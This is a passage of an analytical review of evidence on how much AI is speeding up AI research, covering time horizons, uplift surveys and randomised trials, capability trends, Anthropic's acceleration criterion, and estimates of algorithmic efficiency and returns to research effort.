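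Ramez Naam, a technology writer, came to a less favourable conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He read the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Success rates can rise without moving that horizon much. If agents improve from 85% to 92% on tasks of one to two hours, and from 50% to 70% on tasks of two to four hours, they still reach 80% only on the shorter tasks.

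Agents could also be improving while the horizon stays flat, because researchers choose what to delegate. As agents get better, people give them harder work, and two tasks that would each take a person four hours can differ greatly in how clearly they are specified. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating more high-level tasks over time. Selection can also make agents look better than they are, since people may not delegate tasks they expect agents to fail, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. To separate these effects, a company would have to give successive models the same set of real tasks.

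OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. This breakdown measures how much text agents produce for each kind of work, not how much of that work they do. It may understate planning, because a decision that redirects a month of work can fit in one paragraph.

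OpenAI found that its researchers posted fewer requests for technical support in one of the main internal channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. These observations don't depend on ratings, and they are fairly direct evidence that agents have replaced some human work, though only in troubleshooting.

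### From time horizons to a task share

Because no company publishes its task list, Tadepalli estimated how fast the human-only share is shrinking from METR's time horizons instead. The method rests on four assumptions:

- The time a human expert needs for a task is a good measure of its difficulty.
- A model can do every task that is shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
- Each task counts in proportion to its length.
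- Above a certain length, task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work in tasks longer than T falls as a fixed power of T.

For a model with time horizon h, the formula is then

human-only share = S × (h/h₀)^(−k)

where h₀ is the length at which the Pareto distribution begins, S is the share of all work in tasks longer than h₀, and k is the tail index. A higher k means that less of the work is in very long tasks. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−k). With Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.31, this factor is 0.40, so each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. If people alone could do half of the work at the start, the share would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

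The estimate of k comes from 96 of METR's benchmark tasks that have completion times for skilled people. Three quarters of these tasks take less than 1.3 hours, and the central estimate depends only on the 15 that take more than four hours. Tadepalli also reports results for lower cut-offs and for 246 software issues from a study of experienced open-source developers. The last column of the table assumes that the horizon doubles every 131 days, as it has since 2023 in METR's data.

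| Data and cut-off | Tasks above cut-off | k | Remaining work automated per doubling | Human-only share after a year, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR tasks, 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 30% | 18% |
| METR tasks, 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 40% | 12% |
| METR tasks, 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 60% | 4% |
| Developers' issues, 4 hours | 21 | 1.87 | 73% | 1% |

If task lengths followed a Pareto distribution from one hour upwards, k would be about the same at each cut-off, but it more than doubles between the one-hour and four-hour cut-offs. Either the distribution has a different shape or the sample is too small to show the Pareto pattern. The developers' issues can't be used to tell which, because the developers were asked for issues that would take at most two hours, which removed most of the long ones.

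A larger problem is that METR chose its tasks to test AI models, so they are not a sample of how researchers at an AI company spend their time. Of the 31 tasks in METR's suite listed at eight hours or more, only five have measured times, and the longest of those is 18.5 hours. Research also includes projects that last for months. If a company's work contains more of these long projects than the fitted curve implies, k is too high and the human-only share shrinks more slowly than in the central estimate.

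The tasks are also unusually tidy. METR scores them on sixteen kinds of "messiness", and they average 3.2 out of 16, with none above 8. They are scored automatically, have a clear scope and need little outside context. A model's horizon on messier work is probably shorter. If that horizon grows at the same rate as the one on tidy tasks, the human-only share would be larger than the method estimates at any given time but would shrink just as fast. If it grows more slowly, the method also overstates the pace of automation.

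Treating the horizon as a sharp limit causes a similar difficulty. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours fails half of the four-hour tasks and some of the shorter ones. Tadepalli answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at the same rate, so the choice between them doesn't affect the speed of automation. The choice does affect the estimated level of automation. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is one fifth of its 50% horizon. If the formula puts the human-only share at 5% with the 50% horizon, it gives 41% for somebody who needs the reliability of the 80% horizon.

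Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours in METR's sample. Taken literally, the formula therefore implies that AI would do 26% of the work once its horizon reached four hours, 70% at eight hours and 88% at sixteen. The 26% figure happens to equal Anthropic's result for August 2026, but it counts tasks that a model can complete alone half the time, whereas Anthropic counted work that Claude led under supervision. A company with its own task ratings and its models' horizons on the same tasks could test whether the share rises this steeply.

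### Trials of whole projects

Ratings of separate tasks can also overstate what AI can do, because a project needs all of its steps to go right. An agent that does each of ten steps correctly 90% of the time will complete only about 35% of projects if one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. Some researchers have therefore given agents a complete research question and judged the final result.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have learned the answers from published papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. An index based only on the engineering would have put these projects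 near full automation. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate. Authors may also be strict with work that departs from their own approach, though they know better than most reviewers what a good answer to their question looks like.

Agents did much better in a trial by Anthropic that measured success with a numerical score. According to gentic.news, Claude agents working on an AI safety problem recovered 97% of a gap in performance, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents used 800 compute-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. A numerical score lets agents try many ideas and keep whichever works best. They lose this advantage when somebody has to judge whether a result is interesting or an argument is sound. The trial is good evidence that agents can do this kind of research with little help, but people chose the problem and the measure of success beforehand.

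Anthropic has also tested one part of that judgement, choosing what to do next in a research session. Its best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If the comparison is fair, AI is already useful for some of the "decide" work where OpenAI's agents still produce very little. But choosing a good next step within a project is easier than choosing the project. According to the same account, people are still better at deciding which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end.

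## Measuring how much AI speeds up research

The usual measure of how much AI speeds up research is uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises researchers' output or speed. Knowing which tasks AI can do is not enough to determine uplift. Published figures range from a modest slowdown to a thirteenfold gain, partly because people use "uplift" for four different quantities: speed on a task, output per person, the value of that output, and the speed of AI progress as a whole.

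### How a tenfold gain becomes a gain of 30%

A hypothetical researcher works 40 hours a week, 12 of them on coding. AI makes her coding ten times faster but does not speed up her work in the other 28 hours, and she divides her time as before.

In 12 hours of coding, she now does what used to take 120. Including her other 28 hours, she does 148 hours' worth of work a week, 3.7 times as much as before. The value of her work has risen less, because she has no more ideas to test and no more time to interpret results. Economists often represent this with a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each kind of work to the power of its original share of time. Coding had a share of 0.3, so the value of her work roughly doubles (10^0.3 ≈ 2).

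The effect on AI progress is smaller still, because research also needs compute for experiments and some progress comes from larger training runs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough formula. It assumes that, with compute fixed, the speed-up in algorithmic progress equals the speed-up in labour raised to the power 0.55, and that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress. By this formula, if all researchers gained as much as this one, AI progress would be about 1.3 times as fast.

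| Quantity | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on a coding task | assumed | 10 |
| Output per person | (12 × 10 + 28) ÷ 40 | 3.7 |
| Value of output | 10^0.3 | 2.0 |
| Speed of AI progress | ⅔ × 2^0.55 + ⅓ | 1.3 |

The exponent of 0.55 is a guess. Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give 1.15 and 1.42.

### Why people do different work

When AI makes one kind of work faster, people do more of it. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would probably not have paid anyone to spend four years on those fixes, so they were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

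Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, distinguish the gain on old tasks, the gain in value and the gain on new tasks. The researcher in the example could now repeat her old week in 29.2 hours, a gain of 1.4. The gain is 3.7 on the mix of work she does now. Her gain in value is 2.0, so timing people on their old tasks tends to understate it, and timing them on their new tasks tends to overstate it.

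The overstatement is largest for what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks", nonessential tasks that people do only because AI has made them take so little effort. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

Large time savings on some tasks can also lead to a much smaller gain in total output, because those tasks are only part of the work. METR (2026) discusses an estimate, based on conversations with Claude, that using it cuts the time for a task by 80%, a fivefold gain in speed. If those tasks have a weight of 0.11 in total output, output rises by only about 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because the estimated savings are for the requests people bring to Claude, which may not be typical of their work.

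### Serial and parallel acceleration

"Four times as productive" can mean that each employee works four times as fast, or that the company has four times as many employees. Redwood Research calls these serial and parallel labour acceleration, and considers the serial kind much more useful. If each test in a debugging session depends on the result of the last, one person working four times as fast can finish a week's work in little more than a day, while four people at normal speed may finish barely sooner than one, and they also need time to coordinate.

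### Randomised trials

Randomised trials give the strongest evidence on task speed because they do not rely on anyone's impression of the gain. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI use for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

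That slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they worked on mature projects that they knew well and that had high standards. The gap of about 40 percentage points between how much developers thought AI sped them up and its measured effect is still relevant, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

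METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Developers who used several agents at once also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

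METR could avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same fixed tasks, or by having each developer work either always or never with AI. The second design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Both designs would still measure only speed on tasks, the first of the four quantities. Open-source developers also may not be representative of researchers at an AI company.

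### Surveys

Researchers can use surveys to ask about value directly, but the answers depend on people's judgement. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording.

In one version of the value question, METR asked respondents how long they would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. In another, it asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected higher answers to the second version, because an extra person is worth less than an equal gain in speed, but the answers were not clearly higher. Many respondents may have given a general impression of how useful AI is instead of answering the specific question.

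METR gives other reasons for caution. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

The change in these estimates over time may be more reliable than the estimates themselves, if people exaggerate by about the same factor each year. The median answer to one of the value questions was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026, and an expected 2.5 times for March 2027. However, respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory.

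Anthropic's own survey produced a much higher number. In March 2026, the company polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced the following month. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with the model as without any AI. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 2 times in February.

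Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects that employees would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some Cadillac tasks. But people can still do different work within the same project. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would overstate the gain in value. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than 4, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

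METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers to judge how much their staff gain from AI. Neither METR nor Anthropic has published such a survey.

### Counting output

Records of output do not depend on memory, but someone still has to estimate the output's value. Kwa tried to do this for the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor at Anthropic. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps only with coding, the Cobb–Douglas function gives a 2.83-fold gain (8^0.5).

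This result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5), researchers move time from coding to other work, so coding must have become about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code. Research overall then speeds up by a factor of 2.75. If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), researchers spend most of their time on coding, so coding became only 4.8 times faster, and research speeds up by a factor of 2.91. The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time to maximize research progress, though some may write more code because AI has made it fun.

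The weak assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.83 to adjust for this gives 4.4 times as much code. In one version of Kwa's model, AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Both adjustments together give a gain between 1.84 and 2.08, compared with Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5.

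Nate Rush, a colleague who co-wrote the 2025 trial, thinks the discounts may be larger. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. Kwa's formula would then give a gain of about 1.6. They therefore disagree mostly about the quality of the code, which Anthropic could check by rating samples from before and after 2025.

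Human review can fall behind as output grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers 802 developers at a different company, which had set out to double its output and reached 2.09 times the baseline. The total number of pull requests (proposed code changes) rose 3.1-fold, while the number of developers who reviewed them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

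Quality did not obviously suffer, since the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, but this measure would miss code that is merely unnecessary or hard to maintain. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to acceptance, which offset part of the time saved in writing code. Neither measure shows how much of the extra code was worth having.

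Another approach is to estimate how long the finished work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI used three AI models to do this for changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 yielded work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. But without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently, so Epoch AI treats the estimate as an upper bound on the time saved. The estimates also varied by model, with the highest 2.5 times the lowest for the median change.

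METR (2026) applied a similar method to records of its own staff's work with a coding agent. Estimated time savings for seven people ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold on the tasks for which they used the agent. METR calls these estimates a soft upper bound and believes the true gain in productivity was substantially lower.

### What a fourfold gain would imply

In Redwood Research's essay, Ryan Greenblatt considers what would follow if Anthropic's fourfold figure meant serial labour acceleration. By the formula in the worked example, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. He would then expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4.

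Greenblatt considers a fourfold gain very unlikely. His low-confidence estimate is about 1.55, and he thinks the estimates of Anthropic employees who have considered the question in detail are closer to 1.5 than to 4. Anthropic published almost nothing about how it conducted the poll, and developers in the 2025 trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. These are better objections to the fourfold figure than its dramatic consequence, which is not itself evidence against it.

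Greenblatt also points out a conflict with another of Anthropic's claims. The company estimated that doubling the overall speed of AI progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40 if it observed 4. Greenblatt's formula gives only about 5.3, and he believes a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives about 8. Either Anthropic does not interpret its survey figure as a gain in labour speed, or it thinks labour matters much less to progress than it does in these outside models.

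Anthropic says a large gain is plausible. It reports that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI, and that the survey results are consistent with its other observations. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 partly supports this, since it does not rely on self-reports and leaves out help with work other than coding. But both he and Greenblatt work from public information. A value between 1.5 and 2.5 for spring 2026 fits the evidence better than 4, and Anthropic has the data to narrow the range.

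### Looking for a bend in capability trends

If AI were making research much faster, AI capabilities should be rising faster too. This top-down check avoids having to value individual work and can detect gains that surveys miss, such as those from research that agents do on their own.

Epoch AI's figures show no clear acceleration in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026. The score rose from 150 with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. An earlier acceleration, in the first half of 2024, came before coding agents were widely used, so AI-assisted research is unlikely to have caused it.

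The check can rule out only large effects. The table shows the results of Greenblatt's formula for three estimates of uplift, assuming a rate of 14 points a year without AI assistance.

| Uplift | Speed of AI progress | Expected ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research) | 1.2 | 17 |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 1.4 | 20 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 1.75 | 25 |

An observed rate of 16 is closest to the first row, but it is also consistent with no effect. It doesn't refute the fourfold figure either, because Anthropic's employees reported that gain only in March 2026, which left about six months for it to affect the models in the index. Research at one company could also have accelerated without raising the best score across all companies.

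Claude Mythos Preview looked like such a case. Todd estimates that it represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the index. But outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's index, which covers the whole industry. Todd suggests that Anthropic, which had been behind, may simply have caught up.

He also suggests that Anthropic may have increased its training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. More training compute raises capability even if research goes no faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that five times the training compute adds about 10 index points, or around nine months of progress at 14 points a year. A company that makes such a jump early gets future gains sooner, so the trend bends upwards until the company's compute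 returns to its usual rate of growth.

Conversely, if compute growth slowed while AI made research faster, the trend could stay straight and hide the acceleration. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how much compute each model took to train. Cunningham and colleagues note that little of that information exists for models since 2024.

### Anthropic's twofold criterion

Anthropic uses a version of the top-down check in its risk assessments. It defines a dramatic acceleration as AI causing a sustained doubling of the overall pace of the company's AI progress. Anthropic concluded that it was "well short of" this in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which documents the model's capabilities and risks. It said the acceleration was mostly in engineering, not in research judgement.

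Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved said in interviews with the company that AI models had not given them significant help. Anthropic did not publish the details, which it called research-sensitive. Interviews about particular advances may miss a general speed-up in the engineering around them. Anthropic also argued that any acceleration from AI would have come from earlier models, not Mythos Preview. Greenblatt replies that this makes the case more worrying, because if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause a larger one.

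The criterion is also harder to meet than it may sound. Using the same exponent of 0.55 for labour, Kwa calculates that doubling the pace of research and development would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5. He thinks this would require AI to do more than 90% of coding. Growth in compute does not count towards the doubling. If Anthropic's compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research and development would run about 5.1 times as fast by this formula, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. AI labour would account for a factor of two, just enough to reach the company's threshold.

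## Measuring progress in algorithms and the return on research effort

Extra research speeds up AI progress only to the extent that it produces better algorithms. Researchers cannot observe algorithmic improvement directly, so they infer it from the growth in capability that extra compute does not explain. Economists estimate productivity the same way, from the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain.

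### Efficiency as a residual

Suppose a new model uses ten times the training compute of its predecessor and scores 22 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points. Gaining the other 7 from compute alone would have taken about three times the new model's compute, so the estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency is about threefold.

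Anything that raises the score without appearing in the compute figure counts as efficiency. If the developer used twenty times the compute but outsiders believed it was ten, the true gain is about 1.5-fold, not the estimated threefold. Better training data also count as efficiency, as does practice on problems that resemble the benchmark, even if the model gets no better at anything else.

Developers with large budgets may also have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effect of budget from the effect of methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this kind of bias could cut one widely used estimate of total progress by about a factor of ten.

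The residual can also omit progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give the example of Flash Attention, a method that saves time and energy without changing the number of operations a model performs. A measure that counts operations doesn't include these savings.

### Estimates of the annual rate

The usual reference point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assembled results for more than 200 language models. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, fell by about two-thirds each year.

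Two later estimates cover the "entire stack", which also includes training after pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) put the rate at 3.5-fold a year and that Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) put it at tenfold.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of using models, as opposed to training them, and found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To remove these effects, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, and divided out the decline in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year. Tadepalli takes a more exact figure of 3.2 from their results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but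 notes that it comes from few models over a short period.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 3 | Pretraining to a fixed error in predicting text |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3.5 | All stages of training |
| Ho (2026) | 10 | All stages of training |
| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | 3.2 | Running a model at a fixed benchmark score |

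A threefold annual gain compounds to 27-fold over three years, and a tenfold gain to a thousandfold. One possible reason for the gap between the two rates is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate that this change alone was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. It also made models much more expensive to run, which offset some of the apparent saving in training. An annual rate that includes a jump of this size will be high, and nobody knows whether another will follow.

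The loop depends on both kinds of efficiency, but Tadepalli's efficiency requirement covers only the cost of running models. There is little direct evidence on this, so Tadepalli combines the price estimate with three estimates from training and gets a central rate of 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

Prices at a fixed score can also overstate progress. *The Price of Progress* found that running the newest models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. A company could therefore run many more copies of last year's model on the same chips but fewer copies of this year's. A new ability also has no fixed-score comparison because, as METR (2026) points out, the measure gives a finite number only for a model that can reach the score.

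### Gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to rebuild that gain from its parts.

They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same error. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range gave the largest gain, 1.87-fold. A newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting the network during training) gave 1.67-fold, and a better way to represent word order gave 1.44-fold. Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed the result by less than 5%.

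Multiplying individual gains like these overstated the total. Together with the switch from the older design, they implied a 21.7-fold improvement, but the complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old one. The components work best with others from the same era, so an old component can reduce efficiency more in a modern network than it did in its original setting. The team also included published estimates for better data and other changes it had not tested, but could still explain only about a 76-fold gain at this small scale.

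They then trained the old and new designs at a range of sizes. The old design was the LSTM, a network that processes text one piece at a time and was common before the Transformer appeared in 2017. For each design, the error above an unavoidable minimum followed a simple curve:

excess error = k × C^(−a)

Here C is training compute, and a higher a means that the error falls faster as compute grows. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a Transformer with early-style components. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33. Dividing by C gives the gain from switching:

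gain = constant × C^0.33

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the benefit of switching from an LSTM to a Transformer. In the experiments, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at an easy error target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. The early and modern Transformers had nearly the same scaling exponent, so the component changes since 2017 helped about equally at every scale.

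A second gain that grew with scale came from correcting how developers divide compute between model size and training data. A rule from 2020 recommended too little data for large runs, and the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 fixed this. The mistake wasted more compute as training runs grew.

Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Does the gain depend on scale? |
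|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Correct balance of model size and data | 3.7 | Yes |
| Everything else | 2.6 | No |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

Together, the first two changes give a gain of about 1,309-fold. Because the gains multiply, it is natural to divide them on a logarithmic scale, where these two account for 88% of the total. For a training run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards, the whole decade of progress might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

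The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Modern Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design use only part of the network on each piece of text. If a series of these models is trained with budgets that grow at the historical rate, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. Larger budgets alone increase the advantage over LSTMs, without any new invention.

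This matters for self-sustaining acceleration because the condition holds chips fixed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability is limited by whichever is lower, the quality of algorithms (A) or training compute (T). If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute. AI researchers could then find excellent algorithms that their company lacked the compute to use. Small trials might not identify these algorithms, since the benefit would appear only in large runs.

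The same authors raise a good reply. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected budgets to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that help at the existing size. Past data can't show how many such methods exist.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments provide stronger support for the claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale than for the estimated size of that advantage. The models had at most 29 million parameters, the numbers a network learns, and the curves cover budgets of around 10^16 to 10^17 operations. The 2023 budget is 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly a hundred thousand times the top of that range.

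A small inaccuracy in an exponent has a very large effect over that distance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while holding the error measured at 10^16 operations fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. In a less plausible version of the test, which also changed the fit to the measured data, it ranged from 17-fold to more than 2 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in both versions.

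The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while the team found little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap. The 3.7-fold gain from rebalancing is based on the assumption that developers followed the flawed rule before 2022, but for many models, nobody outside the company knows which rule it used.

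The central total of 3,360-fold is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. Better data, improvements the team did not test or an error in the exponents could each explain the gap. The total equals a gain of about 2.1-fold a year over eleven years. The analysis stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, so it provides little evidence on whether more recent methods depend on scale in the same way.

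### Dividing efficiency growth by research effort

A rate of progress shows nothing about returns until it is compared with the effort behind it. In the Jones equation, the growth rate of efficiency is δ × R^λ ÷ A^β. Write g_A for the growth rate of efficiency and g_R for that of research effort, both in natural logarithms, so that tripling in a year counts as 1.10. Taking logarithms of the equation and following the change over time gives:

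growth of g_A = λ × g_R − β × g_A

During steady progress g_A does not change, so the left side is zero. Rearranging the rest gives the return to research:

λ/β = g_A ÷ g_R

With each input weighted by its share of spending, S, the growth of research effort is:

g_R = S_staff × g_staff + S_experiments × g_experiments + S_inference × g_inference

Suppose staff take a third of spending and grow 2.5-fold a year, while experiment compute takes the other two thirds and grows 3.3-fold. These values are plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models, that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and that the total stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. The natural logarithm of research effort then rises by ⅓ × 0.92 + ⅔ × 1.19 = 1.10 a year, so research effort triples each year.

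If research effort triples each year, a threefold annual gain in efficiency gives a return of 1.0, the value Cunningham and colleagues use. The 2.1-fold rate from the extrapolation gives 0.67, and Ho's tenfold rate gives 2.1. The return can therefore be clearly below or clearly above 1, depending on which published efficiency estimate is used.

The estimated return also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 for efficiency by one of 0.86 for staff alone and gets 1.07. If experiment compute also counts, with the weights in the example, the same efficiency figure gives 0.84. Tadepalli's narrower count suits a model that leaves out experiments, but it attributes to researchers any progress that came from having more chips to test ideas on.

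A company could estimate the growth of its research inputs without counting them by subtracting the growth in input prices from the growth in its total research spending. No suitable price index exists, because the price of compute falls quickly while researchers' pay does not.

The formula also assumes steady progress, which is becoming harder to defend. If research inference compute had a weight of only 5%, the 100-fold rise OpenAI reported over six months would add 0.23 to the growth of effort, compared with about 0.5 from staff and experiments. Any resulting improvements would appear later, so a return calculated over those months would be too low.

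### Published returns

Tadepalli collected the main estimates for software. They include those from the sources already introduced and from Davidson and Houlden's (2025) work on computer vision, the field in which software learns to interpret images.

| Source | Field | Return | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
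| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several software fields | none given | 1–4 |

Only the language-model estimate has an interval entirely above 1, and only slightly at its lower end. The result deserves weight because language models are the field of most interest. But the efficiency growth behind such estimates is a residual, so it includes any errors in measuring compute and data. The ranges also don't all cover the same kinds of uncertainty. Tadepalli constructed the chess range from a standard error of 0.15, which reflects sampling error but not the possibility that the researchers counted the wrong people.

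Algorithmic progress that depends on scale raises a further doubt about estimates of the return on research effort in AI. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs was about 77-fold at 2017 budgets and at least 350-fold at 2023 budgets. Larger budgets produced that increase, but it can be counted as a result of research when algorithmic progress is measured as a residual. With a fixed stock of chips, the increase would have stopped and the return would have been lower.

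Future returns may also be lower than past ones if researchers have already made the easiest improvements. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data, which were both valuable but can't be repeated.

The best single estimate from this evidence is a return near 1, but values from about 0.5 to 2 are hard to exclude. Whether progress would accelerate also depends on the other two terms in the condition.

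### What agents achieve per dollar

The published returns mostly describe human research. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) proposes a measure in dollars for comparing AI agents with people on the same problem. On a small budget, agents often improve an algorithm more than people could for the same money. As the budget grows, agents run out of useful changes while people continue to find them. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two achieve equal progress, and above which hiring people is the better choice.

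METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. The problem resembles real pretraining research in some respects. Muon, an optimiser first developed for the contest, is now widely used. Each attempt takes less than two minutes, so checking results takes fairly little compute.

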